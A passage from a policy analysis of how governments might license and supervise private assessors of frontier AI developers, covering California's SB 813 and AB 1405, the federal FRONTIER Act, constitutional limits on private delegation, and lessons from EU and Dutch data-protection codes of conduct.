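This is broader than the 2025 list, which did not mention documentation or security. Removing an IVO should also be easier than revoking a license under Ball's design, because no developer's legal protection depends on the designation. If Ashby lost its designation, Northgate would only have to find another assessor.

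The public would learn less about assessment results than under the 2025 bill. MROs would have reported every year on the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they had ordered and whether developers had made them. An IVO must report only its methods and any changes to its governance, funding or application. It does not have to name its clients or disclose its findings. The FTC's children's privacy programs left similar gaps.

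### What legal protection remains

Two clauses still affect lawsuits. Under the first, failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. Even if the hospital proved that Northgate had departed from a standard identified under the law, it would still have to prove the rest of its case.

Under the second clause, which dates from July 2026, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This is the weakest of the six forms of protection and the only one that needs no new law. The clause may still help Northgate a little by making it harder for the hospital to keep the audit out of the trial.

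The clause could also hurt Northgate, because it applies even if the audit went badly. If Ashby had warned about the weak safeguard and Northgate had ignored the warning, the hospital would want the jury to see the report. A developer that expects a bad result might therefore prefer not to commission an assessment. Under the 2025 bill, it could have fixed the fault, obtained its certificate and received some protection from liability.

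The Business Software Alliance raised a different problem. Before August, an audit counted as relevant evidence only if it followed a standard that the state had published. The enacted clause refers to standards "identified" under the law but does not define that term, so Northgate might not know before a trial whether its audit qualified. The alliance also feared that audits would become expected in practice and that juries would treat a company that skipped one as careless. Developers would then have a reason to seek assessment, although the legislature did not openly choose to create that incentive.

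### The registry of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open its registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Registration is therefore mandatory for these auditors, whereas becoming an IVO is optional.

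A registered auditor cannot evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed Northgate's monitoring system could not later audit it. The auditor also cannot assign anyone who worked at Northgate in the past 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit. It must disclose in its report what it could not examine and any important gaps in its access. This disclosure rule might have exposed TRUSTe's practice of leaving out most of a client's children's pages. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, and it cannot punish employees who report misconduct to the state.

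Some protections weakened as the bill advanced. The 2025 version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while working on the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Before removing any auditor from the registry, the agency must give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

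The registry may be expensive for such a small market. The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law lets the agency recover its costs through registration fees, but if only a few auditors register, either the fees will be high or the state will have to pay.

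The two laws overlap in a confusing way. SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but another clause says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law. The most sensible reading, given in Anthropic's letter supporting SB 813, is that auditors check a company's internal controls while IVOs test the models themselves. On that reading, Ashby would not have to join the registry to test whether Northgate's model helps people break into networks. It would not need to become an IVO either, because SB 813 does not stop others from assessing models. Designation is therefore mainly a mark of quality for the assessor.

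### Whether developers will seek assessment anyway

California kept the private assessors but dropped the liability protection that was meant to attract developers to them. The Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that a certificate could be valuable simply because businesses, consumers and government buyers would trust it. Fathom later argued that verified companies would gain an advantage over their competitors. The new law will test these claims, since developers now have to justify the cost of assessment mainly by its benefits to their reputation and sales.

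Anthropic's support suggests that at least one frontier developer sees some value in assessment without liability protection. But Anthropic is not typical of the companies a safe harbor is meant to persuade, because it favors compulsory measures. Its letter called SB 813 a "simple but important step" towards requiring safeguards that independent experts would evaluate, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in June 2026 for compulsory testing of the most powerful models.

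The results will be hard to interpret. Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission annual audits from January 2028, the month California's criteria for IVOs are due. Once a developer has paid for that audit, adding a California assessment may cost relatively little, especially since SB 813 requires the agency to let companies reuse similar work where practicable. High participation could therefore result more from the Illinois mandate than from the value of a voluntary assessment. The developers that volunteer may also be the ones that were already careful. And because IVOs do not have to name their clients, the state may not know how many developers took part.

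SB 813 is limited evidence of whether a safe harbor could pass elsewhere, because its liability protection began as near-total immunity, the bill's sponsor hoped to become an operator, and the industry it would have protected mostly opposed it. A bill with narrower protection and a stronger regulator might do better. McNerney's April 2025 amendments moved in that direction, but by then the presumption offered developers so little that they had hardly any reason to fight for it.

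## Deciding who may run a program and when to remove it

California's SB 813 leaves the choice of assessors to an agency that has until 2028 to publish its criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, is much more specific about what an applicant must show, when it must report and which failures should lead to the loss of its license. Unlike a safe harbor, the bill would require the largest developers to hire an assessor whether or not they benefited.

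### Regulatory markets

Such bills draw heavily on the ideas of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In April 2023 they proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Under this proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way to achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators, but it can choose which.

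Hadfield and Clark expect licensing private regulators to work only if the government can clearly state the outcome it wants and measure whether each regulator achieves it. Companies also need several regulators to choose from. The government must supervise the regulators closely and be willing to revoke the license of one that fails or favors its clients.

Frontier AI does not meet the first condition well, because the outcome that matters most is the absence of rare catastrophes. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1 percent chance each year that any one developer causes a catastrophe. Ashby, the hypothetical operator, oversees five developers so badly that the true annual chance for each is 1 percent, ten times the limit. The chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe is still 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, so the agency would probably renew Ashby's license if it looked only at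 outcomes. The agency therefore has to judge Ashby's methods, which takes much of the technical expertise that regulatory markets were supposed to let the government do without.

Competition is also doubtful with so few customers. King argues that no developer wants an assessor that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more than its rivals. But a lenient assessor can also be fast and cheap. Of the incentives King describes, only the threat of losing the license clearly encourages rigor, so rigor depends heavily on how the agency grants and revokes licenses.

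### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text as introduced, sorts companies into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
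- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed IVO for a continuing adequacy assessment.

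The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. To reach it, a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test. King, who supports the bill, points out that a start-up could therefore spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything and never reach that tier. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a company that learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power might escape every duty in the bill. King would require a company to pass only one of the tests and would let officials move the computing threshold in both directions.

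### Getting a license

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Ashby would then submit a plan covering:

1. the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to assess developers;
2. how it would prescribe corrective action and check that developers had taken it;
3. how it would keep its methods up to date;
4. any subcontractors;
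5. the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that Ashby was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it assessed.

Nobody can honestly promise the second of these with today's tests. A strict official might therefore license no one, while a practical one would accept the best plan submitted. The choice matters because the duty to retain an IVO begins only a year after the first IVO with capacity for a client is licensed, so if no applicant were good enough, the duty would never begin. The first version of SB 813 had the opposite problem because it required the Attorney General to designate someone.

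The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test compares only totals, so a model can pass even if its developer skips a worthwhile precaution. Suppose one of Northgate's models has anticipated benefits of $100 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $50 billion. It would pass even if Northgate refused to buy a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk and so prevent $25 billion of expected harm. Under a better standard, assessors would also check whether any further precaution was worth its cost. The Under Secretary could perhaps add that check through the bill's minimum requirements for assessments.

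Independence is hard to define when most of the relevant experts have worked for AI companies. King hopes IVOs will recruit former engineers from the major developers, along with people from insurance and from government AI safety institutes. The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary but requires IVOs to disclose their funding and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. Critics of the first version of SB 813 disliked its self-audits, among other features. Developers would also choose, and presumably pay, their own IVOs.

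A written plan is weak evidence of competence. TRUSTe promised to recheck every seal holder each year and often did not. An agency could test applicants more directly by giving each one a model with weaknesses that the agency had planted or already knew about, and counting how many the applicant finds. The FRONTIER Act does not require such a trial, but the rules under it could.

### Losing a license

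The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license after finding any of the following:

1. Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. It has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change has compromised its independence.
4. Models it verified have fallen short of acceptable risk mitigation.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has broken its other duties under the bill.

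Some of these grounds do not require misconduct. An IVO could lose its license under the fifth ground even if it had done exactly what it promised, which makes sense because testing methods become outdated quickly.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, the IVO keeps its license if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is fair to a careful assessor and gives it a reason to put bad news in writing. It may also encourage defensive reports. Ashby could protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, and the Under Secretary might struggle to tell which of 80 recommendations mattered.

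The supervising office looks fragile for such a large job. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill provides little else for the office. The bill does let the Under Secretary consult expert panels on licensing decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new regime. The Under Secretary would depend on IVOs' reports, and so would need to hear from employees who know that a report is wrong.

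### From a bad report to an emergency order

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore could not get the official report first and press for changes before the government saw it, although the IVO and the developer could still discuss drafts.

Suppose Ashby reports on March 1 that Northgate's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate. Northgate has 14 days, until March 15, to tell Ashby what it has done or intends to do. Ashby then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31, 30 days after the report, Northgate must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes Ashby's opinion, and must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

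If Ashby learns between reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to submit a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier results. The agency could use that power to have a second IVO repeat some of the first one's tests, which would help with the problem that TRUSTe exposed.

The timetable is quick, but its legal force is limited. Northgate could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing Ashby access or missing a report, but the bill contains no penalty for ignoring Ashby's recommendations or receiving an unfavorable opinion. Northgate would have to judge for itself how much embarrassment it could bear, and the government would know about the weakness but have no obvious way to make Northgate fix it.

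If Ashby finds an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order can bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. These orders don't cover a serious weakness that is not yet an imminent danger, and the reporting duties are much milder.

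### Immunity for the assessor

The bill gives IVOs the kind of protection that the first version of SB 813 offered developers. If a model that Ashby assessed while licensed contributes to a catastrophe, people can sue Ashby only for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in pandemics. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules cannot be found to have committed willful misconduct.

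The exception does not cover property. A company whose factory was destroyed could recover nothing from Ashby, even if Ashby had deliberately falsified its report.

There is a good argument for some immunity. Under both the bill and California's SB 53, a catastrophe can mean more than $1 billion in damage. Few organizations would risk claims of that size for a fee of $5 million, and those with no assets to lose might be the most willing. Victims could still sue the developer, which made the model and had the most control over it.

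Near-total immunity still removes a check that would work even when the agency wasn't paying attention. Capping liability would preserve part of that check. If the law limited Ashby's liability for gross negligence to ten times its yearly fee from Northgate, Ashby could owe up to $50 million, an amount an insurer might be willing to cover.

### What the developer gets

The July bill does not shield a developer from lawsuits just because an IVO approved its safeguards. The hospital could still sue Northgate for negligence and use the published summary of Ashby's findings to prepare its case.

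Two other provisions do help developers. The first would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. This responds to the kind of intervention that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Officials might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason. The second provision would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting.

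Both benefit every frontier developer, even one with a terrible assessment, so neither gives a company a reason to do well. A good assessment does have some practical value in the emergency procedure. Northgate could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Ashby's test results might be Northgate's best response to that evidence.

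A state could probably build a safe harbor on this system by telling its courts to presume that a developer took due care if a federally licensed IVO had found the relevant safeguards adequate. The July bill blocks state laws that impose obligations on developers, and such a presumption imposes none. The state would not have to vet IVOs itself, but it would have no say in removing a bad one.

### How the bill changed

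The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that would have temporarily blocked state laws on AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, that draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to have an IVO audit compliance and assess adequacy. The July bill gave the compliance audits to ordinary auditors and kept IVOs for the top tier. This concentrates the most demanding work on the companies that pose the most risk, but leaves IVOs fewer potential clients.

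The draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, responsible for licensing. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale, and protected whistleblowers. The July bill contains none of these provisions. It added the emergency orders, whereas the draft would have required a state or federal attorney general to ask a court to act against a dangerous model, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

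King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states had opposed the draft's limits on state law. The sponsors narrowed those limits. Bullock had called the draft "net-negative as written", but in a press release carried by Capitol Releases described the July bill as flawed but "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of another revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, had not formally joined it by early December.

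### How much power a private body may hold

The US Constitution limits Congress's ability to hand public power to private organizations, which may help the government but must remain subordinate to it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law under which private boards proposed coal prices, because a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

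The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) shows how much a subordinate body can do. It is a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines the firms and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, can change them and reviews its disciplinary decisions. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and a later review might have come too late to save it.

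Courts have disagreed more sharply about horseracing. In 2020 Congress created a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and the Sixth and Eighth Circuits then upheld the amended law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the law's rulemaking provisions but objected to its enforcement provisions, because the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC became involved.

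In June 2025, the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings on the amended law and told the appeals courts to reconsider the cases in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. That case concerned a private company that helps calculate the fees telephone carriers pay into a federal fund. The Court found no improper delegation because the company gave advice and the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions.

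The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe by these standards. An IVO examines, recommends and refers, but only public officials can fine a developer or suspend its model. A federal version of Ball's safe harbor would be more vulnerable, because the hospital would lose its right to sue for ordinary negligence as soon as Ashby issued a certificate, even though no public official had looked at Northgate.

A cautious designer can satisfy the Fifth Circuit's stricter view with little difficulty. The agency should be able to change the code as well as approve or reject it. A certificate could take effect 30 days after the operator sends it to the agency, unless the agency objects. With only about five developers, the agency could review every certificate. A developer facing the loss of its certificate should be able to appeal to the agency first, except in an emergency. A state program has to satisfy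 that state's constitution, and some state courts have been strict about private delegation too.

### Letting the government assess developers itself

If an agency must check every certificate anyway, it could do the assessments itself. CAISI already does some of this work. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that cover testing before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

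Two proposals from late 2026 would give the government a larger role than the FRONTIER Act does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require approval before release but would leave the testing to IVOs. As the table shows, the body that tests a model need not be the one that approves its release.

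| Proposal | Who assesses the most advanced models | Who could stop a dangerous model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | IVOs licensed by CAISI | A court, at an attorney general's request | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | IVOs licensed by a new Under Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Blocks new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
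| FRONTIER Act (revised) | IVOs | The federal government | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The federal government, by withholding approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that public assessment could be faster and more independent because there are few developers. Costs are another reason to prefer public assessment. If a good set of tests for biological and cyber risks costs $30 million to build, three competing IVOs would spend $90 million on work that one public laboratory could do once. If each of the five developers paid $20 million a year, the market would be worth $100 million, the same sum the June draft set aside for CAISI. Government testers can also use classified information about weapons, which a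 private firm may not be able to get.

Supporters of licensing reply that good tests do not exist yet, and that competition is the best way to create them. Ball expects rival operators to invent better tools, and King thinks an open market of assessors would attract top technical talent. Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive marketplace, but it has an interest in the outcome because it had hoped to become an operator in California. A single public tester might settle on a poor method and never find out, because nobody else would be checking. But competition requires several operators, and five customers may support only two. Research grants and prizes could also pay for competing tests without giving their inventors any regulatory power.

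A public assessor can also become a bottleneck. The Institute for Security and Technology noticed this in the federal framework it reviewed, which would require a CAISI evaluation before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, developers could release models that it hadn't evaluated. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model for months.

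Politics is another risk. The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI had to wait for the administration's approval before launching GPT-5.6 broadly. Officials who decide case by case can favor or punish a company. Licensing private assessors reduces this risk only somewhat, since the same officials could pressure an IVO through its license. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help under either system.

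Government testing seems better for the most dangerous capabilities, where secrecy and speed matter and duplication is wasteful. The case for private assessors is stronger for the slower work of examining a company's internal controls, which resembles ordinary auditing. King would also keep a well-funded CAISI to supply shared methods, but without regulatory authority. The main obstacle to the SAFE AI Act is time, because most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, according to Hashim and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would probably start no sooner, because it allows 180 days for rules and another year after the first license.

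A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Developers may therefore choose these private auditors before Congress decides what qualifies or disqualifies one.

### When an operator loses its license

Under Ball's design, revoking Ashby's license would also strip its clients of their protection, so the agency might hesitate to do it. The FRONTIER Act offers no such protection, but it has a similar weakness. A very large developer must retain a licensed IVO, and the bill provides no grace period if that IVO loses its license. With penalties of up to $1 million a day, three developers that each needed 100 days to hire a replacement could in theory owe $300 million. The Attorney General would probably not sue, but the Under Secretary could remove the doubt by writing a transition period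 into the rules.

It makes sense for a safe harbor to treat injuries before and after the revocation differently. Northgate should keep its protection for earlier injuries unless it misled Ashby or knew that the assessment was unsound. Otherwise no developer could rely on a certificate, because an operator's misconduct might come to light years later. But then the people Northgate injured bear the losses from Ashby's mistakes. If the law also gave Ashby the immunity in the FRONTIER Act, they might have nobody to sue except the criminal. A legislature that protects certified developers should therefore leave their assessors liable for at least some of the harm.

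For later injuries, Northgate could have 90 days of weaker protection, such as a rebuttable presumption instead of immunity, if it applied for a new assessment within two weeks. The agency should be able to end even this weaker protection for a model it had specific reason to distrust. Ashby would give its files to the agency so the next assessor did not have to start over. If no other operator existed, CAISI or another public body would have to do the assessment.

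The agency also needs penalties short of revocation. It could fine Ashby, bar it from taking new clients, or make it pay another assessor to repeat its work. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary write rules on corrective action, but any one of the six findings always leads to revocation. An official who thinks revocation is too harsh for a first failure may decline to make the finding, and the failure would go unpunished.

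## What earlier EU codes of conduct achieved

No IVO has yet assessed a frontier developer under a government license, but European regulators have worked with approved industry codes for decades, mostly in privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, requires companies to handle personal data fairly and secure it appropriately for the risk. These duties are almost as vague as the duty of care in negligence law, so the GDPR lets industries spell them out in codes of conduct.

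### How a GDPR code works

Trade associations and other bodies that represent companies may draft a code, according to The DPO Centre's *Article 40*. They send the draft to a national data protection authority, which approves it if it contains appropriate safeguards. If the code covers activities in several countries, the authority must first get an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit.

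A code for private companies also needs a monitoring body, the GDPR's version of a program operator. Under *Article 41*, as published by The DPO Centre, the authority can accredit a body that has shown it is independent and knows the field. The body also needs procedures for admitting companies, reviewing them and handling complaints. If a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must take suitable action, such as suspending the member, and tell the authority. The authority can revoke the accreditation or fine the monitoring body.

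Members of a GDPR code get less protection than members of a COPPA program, who are treated as complying with the law. A company can cite its adherence to a code only as one element in showing that it complied with the GDPR. The data protection authority must also consider adherence when deciding whether to fine the company and how much. The authority can still investigate, and people can still sue for compensation.

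This protection may be worth little. Suppose a cloud company estimates a 2 percent chance each year of a €20 million fine, and expects membership to reduce the fine by a tenth. Membership would save it €40,000 a year on average, which might not cover the fees and staff time.

The code may be more useful as a way to win customers. De Bandt's *The Belgian DPA approves the first EU-wide GDPR Code of Conduct* explains that a business hiring another company to process personal data must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees, and that adherence to an approved code can help demonstrate them. A legislature could create similar demand for certified AI without taking away anyone's right to sue. It could require hospitals and banks to check a developer's safeguards before buying its models, and accept a certificate as evidence of that check.

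### The codes approved so far

In July 2024, the European Commission counted two EU-wide codes and six national ones. By August 2026, the register in the EDPB's *Codes of conduct* listed three EU-wide codes and at least 24 national ones. These counts are a poor measure of growth because several of the national codes date from 2021 and 2022, and authorities may have registered them late.

Two of the EU-wide codes cover cloud computing and the third covers clinical research. The national codes apply to groups as varied as Polish hospitals, German makers of water meters and Danish parish councils. Some associations monitor their own members, as Austria's internet providers do through an advisory board, while the accounting firm KPMG monitors the Polish hospitals.

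The code for cloud infrastructure providers has three accredited monitoring bodies, according to the EDPB. Ball wants AI developers to have a similar choice of operators, but these three bodies all apply the same code. They can compete on price and speed but can't attract clients by writing easier requirements, though they could still apply the code leniently.

### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, noted in its *Response to public consultation on draft EDPB Guidelines on codes of conduct* (2019) that no EU-wide code existed in April 2019, almost a year after the GDPR took effect. Two years later, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct became the first. It applies to cloud providers only when they process data on their customers' behalf, and companies cannot use it to justify sending data outside the EU, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Belgian DPA Approves First EU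 Data Protection Code of Conduct* (2021).

SCOPE Europe, a subsidiary of a German nonprofit that promotes self-regulation, monitors the code and also played a leading part in developing it, according to its own *Call for Evidence by the European Commission on GDPR* (2024). It applied to the Belgian authority for accreditation on August 24, 2020, and sent a revised application the following April. The EDPB gave the code a favorable opinion on May 19, 2021, and the Belgian authority approved the code and accredited SCOPE Europe the next day. Accreditation took almost nine months, longer than the FTC has to decide on a COPPA program.

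The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision n° 06/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021) describes three kinds of check. SCOPE Europe assesses a cloud service before listing it publicly as compliant. At least once a year, it checks a random sample of the code's requirements at each member. It also reviews a service after a significant change, a customer's complaint, a critical news report or an anonymous tip. Under a similar rule, Ashby would have had to review Northgate again as soon as it heard about the reduced monitoring.

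Assessors who find a violation pass the case to a separate complaints committee. SCOPE Europe aims to establish within eight weeks whether a complaint is ready for a decision, and must give the complainant reasons if a decision takes more than three months. Penalties range from a private reprimand to permanently withdrawing verification of all a member's services. If these do not end the violation, SCOPE Europe may demand more reports or inspect the member's premises. The yearly check seems to depend largely on information members supply, so it could miss problems as TRUSTe's reviews did.

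Members pay for the monitoring, but several rules limit their influence:

- SCOPE Europe charges from a fixed price list, which members should not be able to negotiate.
- A member must give notice before leaving, so it cannot threaten to stop paying at once.
- Staff cannot assess a former employer for three years, a longer gap than California's auditor registry requires.
- Nobody may both assess a service and handle complaints about it.

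The register lists SCOPE Europe as both the code's owner and its monitor, which creates another possible conflict of interest. An organization that wants its code to succeed may be reluctant to expel a prominent member.

Each year SCOPE Europe tells the Belgian authority how membership has changed, how many complaints it received and what it decided. The accreditation decision does not require SCOPE Europe to publish these totals, so the public can see which services passed but may not learn how many failed or what the checks corrected. In its 2024 submission, SCOPE Europe said it had seen the benefits of codes first-hand but gave no figures on violations.

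### Why there are so few codes

Businesses told the Commission that the requirements were burdensome, especially having to set up a monitoring body. They also complained of slow approvals and little help from the authorities. Some codes were delayed while officials discussed the same questions for their own guidelines.

SCOPE Europe adds that associations often cannot tell which country's authority should handle an EU-wide code, and that authorities interpret the GDPR differently. Some authorities charge fees high enough to deter applicants. It is also unclear whether minor wording changes must go back to the EDPB. Competitors who meet to draft a code worry about breaking antitrust law, and monitoring bodies worry about being sued over information they must publish.

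SCOPE Europe sells monitoring services, so it has a reason to blame slow procedures instead of weak demand. The GDPR's incentives were probably not as "highly attractive" as it claims, or more industries would have put up with the delays, which matter most when the reward is modest.

A program for frontier AI could avoid some of these problems by making one agency responsible for all of it. But the antitrust problem might be worse, because the five leading developers would be agreeing on how cautiously to build their main products. A public agency could reduce this danger by running the meetings and publishing what the developers decided.

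### What the Dutch learned from 20 codes

The Netherlands began approving industry privacy codes under a 1989 law. *Going Dutch?* (Hirsch, 2013) examined the results through 26 interviews with regulators, industry representatives, privacy advocates and academics, and studied five of the 20 approved codes in depth. The Dutch safe harbor was stronger than the GDPR's because the privacy authority treated a company that followed its industry's code as complying with the law, though courts could disagree.

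Industries mainly wanted codes to clarify what the law required. For example, the law prohibited using data for a purpose "incompatible" with the original one, and banks wanted to use customers' records for marketing. The authority objected to profiles of individual customers, but the banks turned out to need only statistics on which kinds of customers might want a product, so the code allowed those. Some industries also hoped that a code would prevent stricter legislation.

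The authority had fewer than 100 employees and could not have written detailed rules for every industry. Negotiating codes also taught it how companies worked. Private investigators let officials test a draft code against their client files, which were likely to reveal violations. But the negotiations over a code for trade information bureaus, which help to rate people's credit and collect debts, did not reveal that lawyers and bailiffs were illegally giving the bureaus personal information. Officials discovered this only by investigating.

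Some codes took three or four years to negotiate, and the banks' code took five, even though the authority had to reach a preliminary decision within 13 weeks of an industry's application. The two sides avoided this deadline by settling the text before the industry formally applied. By the time the public could comment, officials were already committed to the draft.

Codes lasted five years, and industries seldom revised them during that time. Most then expired before the two sides agreed on a new version, in some cases leaving a gap of years. Participants who have spent years reaching an agreement are reluctant to reopen it. This record seriously weakens the argument that private codes can keep up with AI better than government rules.

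Negotiation also weakened at least one rule. Private investigators had to notify the people they had investigated, but employers often did not want an innocent employee to find out. The authority agreed to let the employer notify the employee instead, and nobody had to check whether it had. A former official told Hirsch that the authority had known this was "a very weak point" but had not pressed it. Another difficulty was that industry wrote the drafts, so officials mostly reacted to its wording.

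The authority sometimes held firm. It insisted that trade information bureaus get people's consent before asking their landlords or employers about them. The bureaus refused, the talks collapsed and their code expired.

Little was known about whether companies followed the codes. Asked whether banks were following theirs, a lawyer for the banks' association said, "we don't know". Trade associations were keen to expel disreputable small firms but rarely checked their established members. They waited for complaints, which seldom came because people know little about how companies use their data. The bureaus' association had received only six complaints since 2003.

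The Ministry of Justice commissioned the only thorough evaluation, which covered the private investigators. In more than half of their cases, the investigators broke the rule requiring them to use the least intrusive method. They also often failed to notify innocent employees, which the weak notification rule had made likely. The investigators' association responded by requiring members to hire independent auditors, but Hirsch thought it was too early to judge the effect.

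A lenient code can also affect people outside the industry that wrote it. In one Dutch case, an investigator drove past an insurance claimant's home every three hours for four days. A court ruled in 2007 that this did not violate the claimant's privacy, largely because the investigator had followed the industry's code. Some insurers then adopted the code for their own staff, although it did not bind them. A court hearing the hospital's case against Northgate might likewise consult Ashby's code even if Northgate had never joined the program.

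Hirsch wanted consumer groups to take part in negotiations, but Dutch regulators warned that companies would stop sharing information if critics were present. As a compromise, a Dutch lawyer suggested that industry and government write a draft together and that advocates join before the agency commits itself. AI developers might also speak more freely about their models' weaknesses under this arrangement.

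Hirsch's evidence comes largely from people who helped negotiate the codes, and the authority allowed an interview with only one serving official. The study does not compare the codes with rules a regulator wrote alone, so it cannot show which are stricter. Several interviewees credited a Dutch tradition of seeking consensus, which other countries may lack.

### The disinformation code

The Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as self-regulation by online platforms and other companies. After reviewing the code's first period, the European Commission published guidance in 2021 on fixing its shortcomings. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 34 signatories presented a stronger version on June 16, 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. These include keeping advertising away from disinformation, labeling political ads and giving researchers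 more data.

The new code made commitments easier to check. Signatories report on indicators for each EU country, the largest platforms every six months and the others once a year. But signatories write these reports themselves, and each chooses which commitments to accept, so a good report may cover only a few of them.

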